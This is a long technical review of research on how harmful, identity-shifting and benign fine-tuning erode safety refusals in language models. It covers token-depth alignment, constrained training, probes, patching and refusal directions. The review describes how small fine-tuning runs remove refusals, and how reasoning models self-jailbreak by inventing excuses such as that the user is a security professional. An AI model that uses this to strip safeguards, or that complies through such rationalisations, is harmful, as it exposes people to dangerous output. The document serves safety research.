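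Real models are less extreme, but they show the same pattern. Qi and colleagues compared the token predictions of aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, written by a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its safety. The KL divergence between the versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when given forty. Even base models became much safer when their responses began with a refusal.

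Qi and colleagues attribute this to how rarely safety training covers responses that begin harmfully. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When the model instead learns from rewards on its own responses, it soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later found the same profile in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 early in the response and 0.5 later, so the later tokens also change, but less. They attribute the decline to training gradients that weaken with position.

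Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a more specific reason. Once a refusal has started, even a base model can predict how it will continue, so the later tokens leave little to learn. They prove that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, its output probabilities respond little to changes in its final scores (the squared size of the response is below 2ε). The measured probabilities were only around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised version of what happens. Lyu and colleagues also found that some attacks act well beyond the first tokens, so token depth doesn't account for every weakness in alignment.

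### What harmful training does to each token

To see which output tokens harmful fine-tuning affects most, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the hundred harmful examples from the 2023 comparison, in batches of 64. ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At the start of training, the loss and gradients were far larger at the first few tokens of the response than at later ones. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models was soon largest at the first few tokens too.

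More recent models also rarely begin with a refusal after harmful fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, found that this fine-tuning cut the probability of an opening refusal in five models from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

The KL curve can't show that harmful training leaves later tokens unaffected, because Qi and colleagues measured it along responses written by the fine-tuned model. By the tenth token, such a response has usually begun to comply, and a shallowly aligned model would often continue it too. The two models therefore agree at later positions partly because the aligned model already had little safety there. Testing whether harmful training can also remove safety deeper in the response requires starting with a model that is safe at those positions.

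### What benign training does to each token

Qi and colleagues then looked at two ordinary tasks, summarising chats from SAMSum and turning questions into database queries with the SQL Create Context dataset. Here too, the first few tokens had much larger gradients than the rest. Most of the damage came in the first ten gradient steps, after which ASR was 22.1% for SAMSum and 13.6% for the database task. After more than 600 steps it was only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%.

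The gradients are large for a different reason, though. On ordinary requests, the aligned model has learned to open with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start directly with the summary or the query. Because the model assigns high probability to its usual opening, it gets a large correction at the first token. These benign examples push the model away from friendly openings on harmless requests, whereas harmful examples push it away from opening with a refusal on harmful ones.

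Qi and colleagues suggest that unlearning a friendly opening makes the model refuse less because the large early updates overgeneralise and disturb its openings on all requests, including its refusals. This fits the evidence that benign data can do damage even when the model never refused any of it. But it is only a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weaker than for harmful training. For benign data, Qi and colleagues plot only gradient sizes, not loss or KL divergence. A large gradient at the first token also doesn't mean that the first token of a *refusal* changed most. And they used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so large gradients at the opening mainly mean that those tokens dominate the direction of the update, not that they make it proportionally bigger.

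*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of which tokens cause safety to degrade, also found the largest shifts in the first few generated tokens. But tokens in the middle and later in the response shifted significantly too, and they included innocuous words as well as openly harmful ones.

Llama-2 has almost the same attack success rate after two steps of harmful training (22.4%) as after a full run on SAMSum (about 23%), so comparing the two models' KL curves would be a fair test of whether the damage falls on the same output tokens.

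### Holding the first tokens in place

If erosion depends on changes to the opening tokens, preventing those changes should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual fine-tuning loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ] )

averaged over the training examples. Here π_θ is the model in training, π_aligned is the original aligned model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds position t.

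The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ dₜ), where dₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so dₜ is zero, the weight is 1, and the constraint has no effect. As the model learns the training answer, dₜ grows and the weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a target token has become e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was, its weight is 0.76 at the first position, 0.24 at the next four, and 0.95 after that. The model soon stops changing the first few tokens of its answer but can keep learning the rest.

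On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced ASR from 88.9% to 4.6% after harmful training, from 79.5% to 8.1% after identity-shifting training (with the dialogues from 2023 expanded to a hundred), and from 23.4% to 3.2% after training on SAMSum. The SAMSum model's summaries were nearly as good as before. A weak constraint of 0.1 at every position left ASR after harmful training at 86.2%, so the tighter constraint on the opening tokens protected the model from harmful data.

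These results appear to favour a shared mechanism, because the same intervention prevented most of the damage in all three cases. But the constrained runs, unlike the standard ones, also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues included it because the constraint has no effect at the start of training. They also tested the constraint and warm-up separately, and the results for Llama-2 are quite different for harmful and benign data.

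| Training data | Standard training | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Warm-up had no effect on the erosion from harmful training, but it prevented nearly all the erosion from SAMSum. The constraint removed about two thirds of the ASR from harmful training and did nothing for SAMSum. Either change alone was enough to prevent the erosion from the database task. With identity-shifting training, each change helped somewhat, but only the combination brought ASR below 10%.

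Qi and colleagues emphasise that the constraint accounts for most of the improvement. That is true of harmful training but not of SAMSum, where a gentler start to training achieves almost the same result without protecting any particular token. The 3.2% figure is therefore very weak evidence about whether SAMSum causes its damage by changing the first five tokens.

The failure of the constraint alone doesn't rule out damage at the opening tokens either. Most of the damage from SAMSum occurs within ten steps, when the constraint is weakest, so the model's openings may have changed before the constraint took effect. One way to settle this would be to leave the first five tokens out of the loss from the first step, without warm-up. If ASR still reached 23%, the benign damage would have to come from training on later tokens.

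In the table, benign erosion on Llama-2 depended heavily on how abruptly training began. The model learned to summarise equally well with warm-up, so the loss of safety was an avoidable side effect. Harmful training eroded safety whether it started abruptly or gently, as one would expect if the examples directly teach the model to comply. This difference in the training signal fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show what each kind of training changed inside the model.

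The constraint has been less reliable on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) retested it with LoRA on datasets that were 10% harmful and 90% ordinary task data. The table gives ASR on the StrongREJECT requests.

| Model | Ordinary task | Standard training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 89.5% | 26.5% |
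| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.7% | 15.9% |

Even the good results depend on the test. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Qwen model trained with GSM8K still had an ASR of 80.0% under the constraint, compared with 94.5% without it. So either less of the damage falls on the first five tokens in newer models, or the original settings of βₜ don't constrain those tokens enough. The study's own method, which protects a set of fifty refusal-related tokens throughout the response, kept Llama-3.1-8B's ASR at 1.0%. This is some evidence that positions beyond the fifth matter, but the method also differs from the constraint in other ways.

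This rerun provides little evidence about benign erosion. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on news classification with no harmful examples, ASR went from 1.6% to 1.3%, so there was no damage for the constraint to prevent.

### When safety goes deeper than the opening

A better test of token depth starts with a model that can still refuse after beginning a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues made one by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it was given between 1 and 100 tokens from the start of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. They also included Alpaca requests with the original model's answers, so that it would respond to ordinary requests as before.

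The new model continued to differ from the base model much further into harmful answers. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the new model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original model. With forty tokens, the rates were 4.5% and 57.0%. Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the same data, without warm-up or constraint.

| Training data | ASR, original model | ASR, deepened model |
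|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Deeper alignment prevented most of the safety loss from benign fine-tuning. It also reduced the damage from adversarial fine-tuning, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern. If SAMSum mainly disrupts how the model begins its answers, the deepened model can start badly and still recover, because the later refusals it learned remain intact. Harmful examples contain whole harmful answers, so they train the model to continue such answers as well as begin them, and can weaken the deeper safeguard too. The original model couldn't have shown this difference because it had almost no safeguard beyond the opening.

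The identity-shifting result is harder to explain this way because those examples contain no harmful answers. They do teach the model to obey throughout a response, which may be enough to override a later refusal. The identity-shifting data still behaved much more like the harmful data than like SAMSum here, which counts against the idea that only harmful content makes the damage deep.

The table has two other possible explanations. One is dose. SAMSum did far less damage to the original model than harmful training did, so a modest improvement in robustness might be enough to prevent the damage from SAMSum but not from harmful training. The two-step harmful model, at 22.4%, would again be the right comparison. If two steps of harmful training also left the deepened model near 2%, the asymmetry would be a matter of degree.

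The other is that the deepened model had received more safety training. Half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals from the first token, and these may have made the start of its responses harder to change. A control model trained on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals only would show how much of the benefit came from depth. Until someone compares such models at equal ASR, I would treat this as moderate evidence for the hypothesis, and the best so far from studying output tokens.

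### Reasoning models

Most leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token they generate is no longer the first token of the reply. For these models, the question is whether safety still depends on the beginning of the output, and whether benign fine-tuning still damages it there.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason on harmless maths, science or code problems. ASR on StrongREJECT was below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. They used a much lower threshold for harmfulness on the five-point scale than Qi and colleagues did, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Llama-2. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on only about a thousand problems.

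In many of the failures, the model justified complying with assumptions that nothing in the request supported, such as that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, and in more than 85% of those cases the model had recognised that the request was harmful. When Yong and Bach strengthened the model's internal signal of harmfulness just after this reasoning, refusals could return. So benign training can change what happens well into the output, which fits poorly with the prediction that it mainly alters the opening. The findings fit the broader idea of suppression better, because the model still recognises harm but complies anyway.

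However, the excuses may come after the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted eventual refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. Once a model had written about a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The study tested finished models, not the effect of fine-tuning, but it shows that the decision can still come near the start when a model writes a long chain of thought.

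Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the same place in *First Token Matters*. They compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) with ordinary safety-trained models of the same families. The internal refusal signal was partly similar in the two groups while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related token cut ASR from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

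This looks like suppression at the first token, but the comparison doesn't follow one model through training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model started from Llama-3.1-8B, not from the safety-trained Instruct version that Yang and colleagues compared it with. The model may therefore never have had the refusals it appears to have lost.

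Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that models differ in how early in the output compliance or refusal becomes fixed. They chose requests for which the outcome depended on the reasoning, then regenerated the rest of the output from successive points. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two almost identical first sentences led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

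Safety training can therefore change which output tokens a model's safety depends on. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on safety data their KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before deciding, and the divergence between the trained and untrained versions spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. If the results from the deepened Llama-2 carry over, models like these should withstand benign fine-tuning better than harmful fine-tuning.

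## What do harmful and identity-shifting training change inside the model?

The most direct comparison of harmful and identity-shifting training is still the May 2024 study by Leong and colleagues, who used two equally harmful versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They found that harmful training weakened an internal signal that marks harmful requests, while identity-shifting training left it almost unchanged.

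### How to read a model's internal state

Llama-2-7B passes each token through 32 layers. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(ℓ) comes from its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability.

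A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream reveals some property of the request, such as harmfulness. Leong and colleagues chose the weights by subtracting one average from another:

d = (average x on harmful requests) − (average x on harmless requests)

The inner product of d and x then gives each request a score, which should be higher for harmful requests. Researchers grade probes in two ways, which can give different results. The AUC (also called AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Accuracy and the related F1 score depend on a fixed cut-off. Suppose harmful requests score between 2 and 4, harmless ones score between −4 and −2, and the cut-off is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the AUC is still perfect, but the probe now classifies every request as harmless. Even a perfect probe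 shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state already makes likely. Researchers can also apply it to the output of one attention or MLP block to measure that block's direct effect on each token's score. It misses indirect effects, such as an early layer causing a refusal by changing what a later layer does.

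Activation patching is the only one of these tools that tests cause and effect. It copies internal states from one model into another, or between two runs of the same model. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb but will explain how to make a pie. If copying one state from the bomb run into the pie run makes the model start with "Sorry", that state carried information that leads to refusal.

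### Matching the two models

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages: recognising that the request is harmful, opening with a refusal phrase, and completing the refusal without unsafe content. Harmful and identity-shifting training both damaged the third stage, but their effects inside the model differ most clearly in the first two.

The harmful training used ten requests from AdvBench, paired with compliant answers from an uncensored model, each checked by hand. The identity-shifting training reused the ten dialogues from the 2023 experiment. That run made five passes over the data with all ten examples in a single batch, so it changed the weights only five times.

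To match the two models, they picked the saved versions with the closest harmfulness scores. Roughly three quarters of the responses got the top harmfulness score. They also dropped the system prompts used in training, after checking that this barely affected the scores. The obedient system prompt that complicates the 2023 figures is therefore absent from this comparison.

### Recognising a harmful request

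Leong and colleagues first used patching to trace how the model produces a refusal. They wrote 55 harmful requests and made a harmless version of each by changing as few words as possible. Patching between the two versions showed that, at around layer 10, information about the harmful words moves to the start of the template text that follows the request. By about layer 14 it has reached the last token of the prompt, and later layers turn it into a refusal.

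They next trained a probe at each layer of the aligned model to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They then applied the same probes to the two fine-tuned models. The probes worked very well in the aligned model from about layer 14 to the end, and the results for the identity-shifted model were nearly the same. In the model trained on harmful answers, the probes also worked well after layer 14, but their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19. The pattern held on a second test set, drawn from the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

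Harmful training moved the model's representations of harmful requests much further than its representations of harmless ones. Identity-shifting training moved both about as far as harmful training had moved the harmless ones. Leong and colleagues conclude that the identity shift is orthogonal to the direction of harmfulness, meaning that it doesn't change a request's position along that direction. Equal distances can't establish this, because shifting every request by the same amount *along* the harmfulness direction would also produce them. The probe results are better evidence, because a large shift of that kind should have lowered the F1 score.

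### Starting the refusal

Both models had to become less likely to open with a refusal. Leong and colleagues measured this by the change in the logits of common first tokens, calling a token suppressed if its logit fell by more than 1 and boosted if it rose by more than 1.

| Change in first-token logits | Harmful training | Identity-shifting training |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed tokens, average | −7.0 | −3.9 |
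| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Boosted tokens, average | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Most boosted tokens | "1" (+12.9), "Below" (+5.6) | "Ful" (+9.1), "Of" (+8.6) |

Most of the suppressed tokens are typical ways to begin a refusal, though a few, like "Hello", are not. The two averages cover slightly different lists of tokens, but the contrast is a little larger for the eight tokens that appear in both, at −8.0 and −3.9. The boosted tokens reflect the training data. Harmful answers often start as numbered lists, and "Ful" is presumably the start of "Fulfilling", a word an obedient agent might use.

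Only differences between logits affect the model's output probabilities, so the changes to refusal and compliant openings should be considered together. On average, harmful training shifted the difference between them by 11.1 toward compliance, and identity-shifting training shifted it by 7.8. Even the smaller shift multiplies the odds of a compliant opening relative to a refusal by more than 2,000, which is enough to reverse a strong preference for refusing. Both kinds of training raised the logits of compliant openings by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the gap between 11.1 and 7.8 comes from how much each lowered the logits of refusal openings.

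The logit lens suggests that, in both models, the last layer's MLP contributed most to the shift, mainly by favouring compliant openings. The attention blocks after layer 23 also favoured them. Harmful training also made the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 contribute less to refusal tokens, but identity-shifting training did not significantly reduce the MLPs' contribution to those tokens.

The affected MLPs are in about the same layers where the harmfulness probe starts to fail. Leong and colleagues infer from this overlap that harmful training blocks the refusal signal by changing these MLPs. That is plausible, but the overlap is only correlational evidence. They didn't patch the original MLP outputs back into the fine-tuned model to see whether refusals returned.

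### One category, two mechanisms

On this account, the identity-shifted model still has most of the mechanism for refusing a harmful request. Its middle layers push towards "Sorry" about as strongly as before, but its upper layers then push harder towards "Of course". This fits the definition of suppression well. The upper layers of the model trained on harmful answers push towards compliance in the same way, but the refusal signal has also weakened before it reaches them, so this change is closer to removal.

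The result at the recognition stage is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that adversarial training removes more of a model's safety than benign training does. Identity-shifting data is adversarial by intent, but its effect at this stage is what the hypothesis predicts for benign data. If this result holds generally, the effect may depend mainly on whether the training data contains harmful requests. That would make sense, because only the harmful examples directly train the model to stop treating harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The model can fit the identity-shifting examples by learning to open every response in a new way.

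Harmful training may have changed the model in the same way as identity-shifting training, only more strongly. Harmfulness scores can't rise much above 4.5 out of 5, so two models with equal scores can differ a lot in how strongly they favour compliance, and the 11.1 and 7.8 suggest that these two did. But a difference in strength doesn't fully explain the results. If identity-shifting training were a weaker form of the same process, all of its effects should have been smaller, yet it boosted compliant openings almost as much and moved harmless requests about as far. Comparing the two models at a lower harmfulness score, where neither is close to the ceiling, would be a better test.

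It is also unclear whether the probe detected harmfulness or the decision to refuse, because the aligned model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent the two as separate directions, which are nearly unrelated in Llama-2 (a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical).

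Harmfulness and refusal also appear at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where only one of the two was present, such as harmful requests that the model answers. At the last token of the user's request, these resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text, they resembled other requests that the model answers. Leong and colleagues placed their probe at the last token of the whole prompt, so it may have measured the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

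To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more informative, because pushing a model towards refusal might itself produce "No".

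If the probe was detecting the refusal decision, the identity-shifting result is more striking, because the model would be reaching something like its old decision to refuse and then complying anyway. The harmful-training result would be less surprising, since a model that no longer refuses would be expected to lose that decision, though it might still recognise harm well. Zhao and colleagues did find that training models to accept harmful requests had minimal impact on their internal judgement of harmfulness.

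### Tests on newer models

Later experiments support this reading of harmful training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models and a Qwen coding model on 300 harmful examples each. The models then answered 97.0% to 98.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, yet probes in their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97.

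This result and the drop after layer 19 could both be true of the same model, because the two studies used different probes. Tian and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, whereas Leong and colleagues reused probes from the aligned model. If fine-tuning moves the information to a different direction, a new probe can still detect it but a reused one fails. The model's own later layers might fail to pick it up for the same reason.

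Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, came closer to repeating the original test. They trained six newer models on a hundred harmful examples each and applied probes from the aligned versions without refitting them. The AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across models, layers and training runs, so the probes usually still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. But with the original cut-off, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the apparent loss came from all the scores shifting together, as in the example where every score falls by 5.

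After resetting the probe's cut-off using harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues also found lower accuracy in the later layers of two models. On OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96–97% at layer 9 to 63–70% at layer 24. That is about what a probe that always answered "harmful" would have scored (67%), since two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B declined less, from 81–89% to 72–74%. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy dipped at layer 28 but recovered by layer 36, so the pattern in Llama-2 isn't universal.

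A control in the same study makes all of these probe results harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to three base models, which had no safety training, and got AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. So most of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones comes from pretraining, and safety training adds only a little.

Suppression, however, means that the structure learned in safety training survives, and a probe that still works after fine-tuning may be detecting something the model learned before safety training. This weakens both the case that harmful training merely suppresses safety and the probe evidence for the identity-shifted model. The logit-lens result is more useful for the identity-shifted model, because a preference for answering harmful requests with "Sorry" is much more likely to come from safety training. If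 the middle layers still have that preference, part of what the model learned in safety training has survived.

Lee and colleagues also used patching between models. As the harmfully trained model generated each token, they replaced its entire internal state at one layer with the aligned model's state on the same text. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to at most 5%, while patching at layer 15 raised it to 77–91%, close to the aligned model's 92–96%. The other five models had a similar jump, roughly between halfway and four fifths of the way through the network. When they inserted the aligned model's state from a harmless prompt instead, refusals stayed near zero.

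So the later layers of a harmfully trained model can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input. Unlike the probe results, this is causal evidence that safety structure survives. It also conflicts with the Llama-2 results, where the signal was intact up to layer 19 and then faded. If the upper layers had been responsible in Llama-3.1, a clean state at layer 15 should have faded in the same way.

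The training method may explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues used LoRA on the attention matrices only, so their training couldn't directly change the MLPs that Leong and colleagues blame. When they froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful training still eliminated refusals, this time by changing the layers above. Harmful training can evidently break refusal in more than one place, depending on which weights are trainable. So if refusal breaks in different places in two fine-tuned models, that is weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the same weights were trainable in both.

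These later experiments all concern harmful training. The claim that identity-shifting training leaves the refusal signal intact still rests on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and ten training dialogues. A good way to test it would be the method in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), which patches a refusal direction from the base model into models jailbroken by different means. If identity-shifting training leaves the signal in place and overrides it near the output, restoring that direction in the middle layers should do little for the identity-shifted model, which never lost the signal, and should help the harmfully trained model more.

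### How far harmful training moves the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard*, from May 2026, gives a more detailed account of harmful training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to raise ASR on AdvBench to 70.5% with LoRA. To see what had changed inside, Asif and Amiri measured several directions that together govern refusal, which they call a refusal cone. With k such directions b₁ to bₖ, the cone is the set of all sums

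α₁b₁ + … + αₖbₖ, with every α at least zero

They took the directions from the aligned model and collected them in a matrix B₀. For a harmful request with internal state h, they then tracked four quantities during training:

- Projected magnitude, ‖B₀ᵀh‖, is how strongly the request activates the original refusal directions. They set it to 1 at the start.
- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto those directions.
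- Cone drift compares B₀ with a new set of directions Bₜ, which they estimated from the fine-tuned model. It equals 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗/k, where ‖·‖∗ adds up the matrix's singular values. It is 0 if both sets span the same space and 1 if the two spaces are at right angles.
- Interference is the share of a training step's effect on h, measured by length, that falls within the original refusal directions.

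| Measure | Aligned model | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Projected magnitude | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% |

All of these changed steadily as ASR rose. The final ASR is well below 70.5%, probably because this run used a different training method. The run's last values match those Asif and Amiri list for ReFT at layer 16. ReFT trains small edits to the model's internal states without changing its weights. Drift was highest at layer 16, compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24.

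After training, harmful requests also activated the refusal directions less evenly. Each of four directions had about a quarter of the total activation in the aligned model, but after training the first had 46% and the fourth had 14%. Asif and Amiri interpret this as a more brittle form of refusal, since it depends more on a single direction.

These figures suggest that training moves the directions more than it erases them. A drift of 0.31 means that the old and new directions still have an average cosine of 0.69. Harmful requests also still activate the old directions about two thirds as strongly as before. But *RefusalGuard* gives no comparable figures for harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether the weaker activation still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

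The first two rows of the table report almost the same change, because alignment is defined here as the projected magnitude divided by the length of h. An initial alignment of 0.91 would mean that four directions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, account for 83% of the squared length of h, which is a surprisingly large share for refusal alone. The four directions may also capture something common to all requests, in which case part of the decline is unrelated to safety.

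There is some causal evidence that movement along these directions matters. When Asif and Amiri moderately penalized this movement during training, drift ended at 0.11 and ASR at 12%. The penalty may also have protected the model partly by limiting how much it could learn from the harmful examples.

Neither *RefusalGuard* nor Leong and colleagues measured these internal changes after benign training. *RefusalGuard* includes models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks but reports only their behaviour. Drift in the refusal direction is unlikely to be specific to harmful data, because *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found substantial drift during ordinary instruction tuning in all three models it examined.

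## What does benign training change inside the model?

The most detailed study of a benignly fine-tuned model's internals is by Guo and colleagues, who argue that ordinary training leaves the refusal signal in place but lets a stronger compliance signal overtake it near the output. Identity-shifting training had a similar effect on Llama-2. Guo and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis of the two signals supports their argument fairly well, but their two most striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

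### A hundred ordinary examples

Guo and colleagues made safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training each on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. This lowered ASR on HEx-PHI from 6.2% (Llama) and 7.3% (Qwen) to zero. They then fine-tuned the original and safer versions on 100 ordinary examples for five epochs, updating all the weights. The table gives ASR after this fine-tuning.

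| Model and data | Instruct version | With 256 extra refusals | With about 10,000 extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Even 10,000 extra refusals gave little protection, and none for Qwen with Alpaca. A Llama version that learned to refuse through preference training did no better, reaching 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

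Benign training eroded knowledge less than safety. Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama and Qwen on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The Alpaca training lowered SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. They take this as evidence that safety is unusually fragile.

The training also considerably weakened Llama's general abilities, though. The version with 10,000 extra refusals fell from 63.1% to 47.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The equivalent Qwen model fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, so Qwen is better evidence that something specific to safety broke. However, the internal measurements come from Llama.

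On StrongREJECT, benign training raised that Llama version's attack success rate from 9.5% to 53.0%, close to the Instruct version's 55.2% before any fine-tuning. On that test, the model seems to have lost only the safety that the extra refusals had added. The internal results may therefore apply more to this added safety than to Meta's safety training.

### How sensitive refusal is to the weights

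Fisher information measures how much a model's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and a single weight w sets its probability of refusing, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w rises slightly, the log-probability of refusing changes at a rate of 1 − p and that of complying at a rate of −p. Fisher information is the average of the squared rates, weighted by how often the model produces each output:

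F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Changing w by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of about ½Fδ² between the old and new outputs. F is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time (p = 0.5), but only about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time (p = 0.99), so the same small change produces about 25 times as much KL divergence in the first case.

With many weights, F becomes a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. They estimated it for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. For comparison, they did the same with 100 SciQ questions and their correct answers.

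Before the added safety training, refusal depended on fewer directions than science knowledge did. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. The added training made refusal roughly a hundred times less sensitive across most of the network.

After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In the last layer's MLP, the sharpness of the output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a narrow route through the late layers, and that benign training disrupts this route but leaves the model's knowledge of harm intact.

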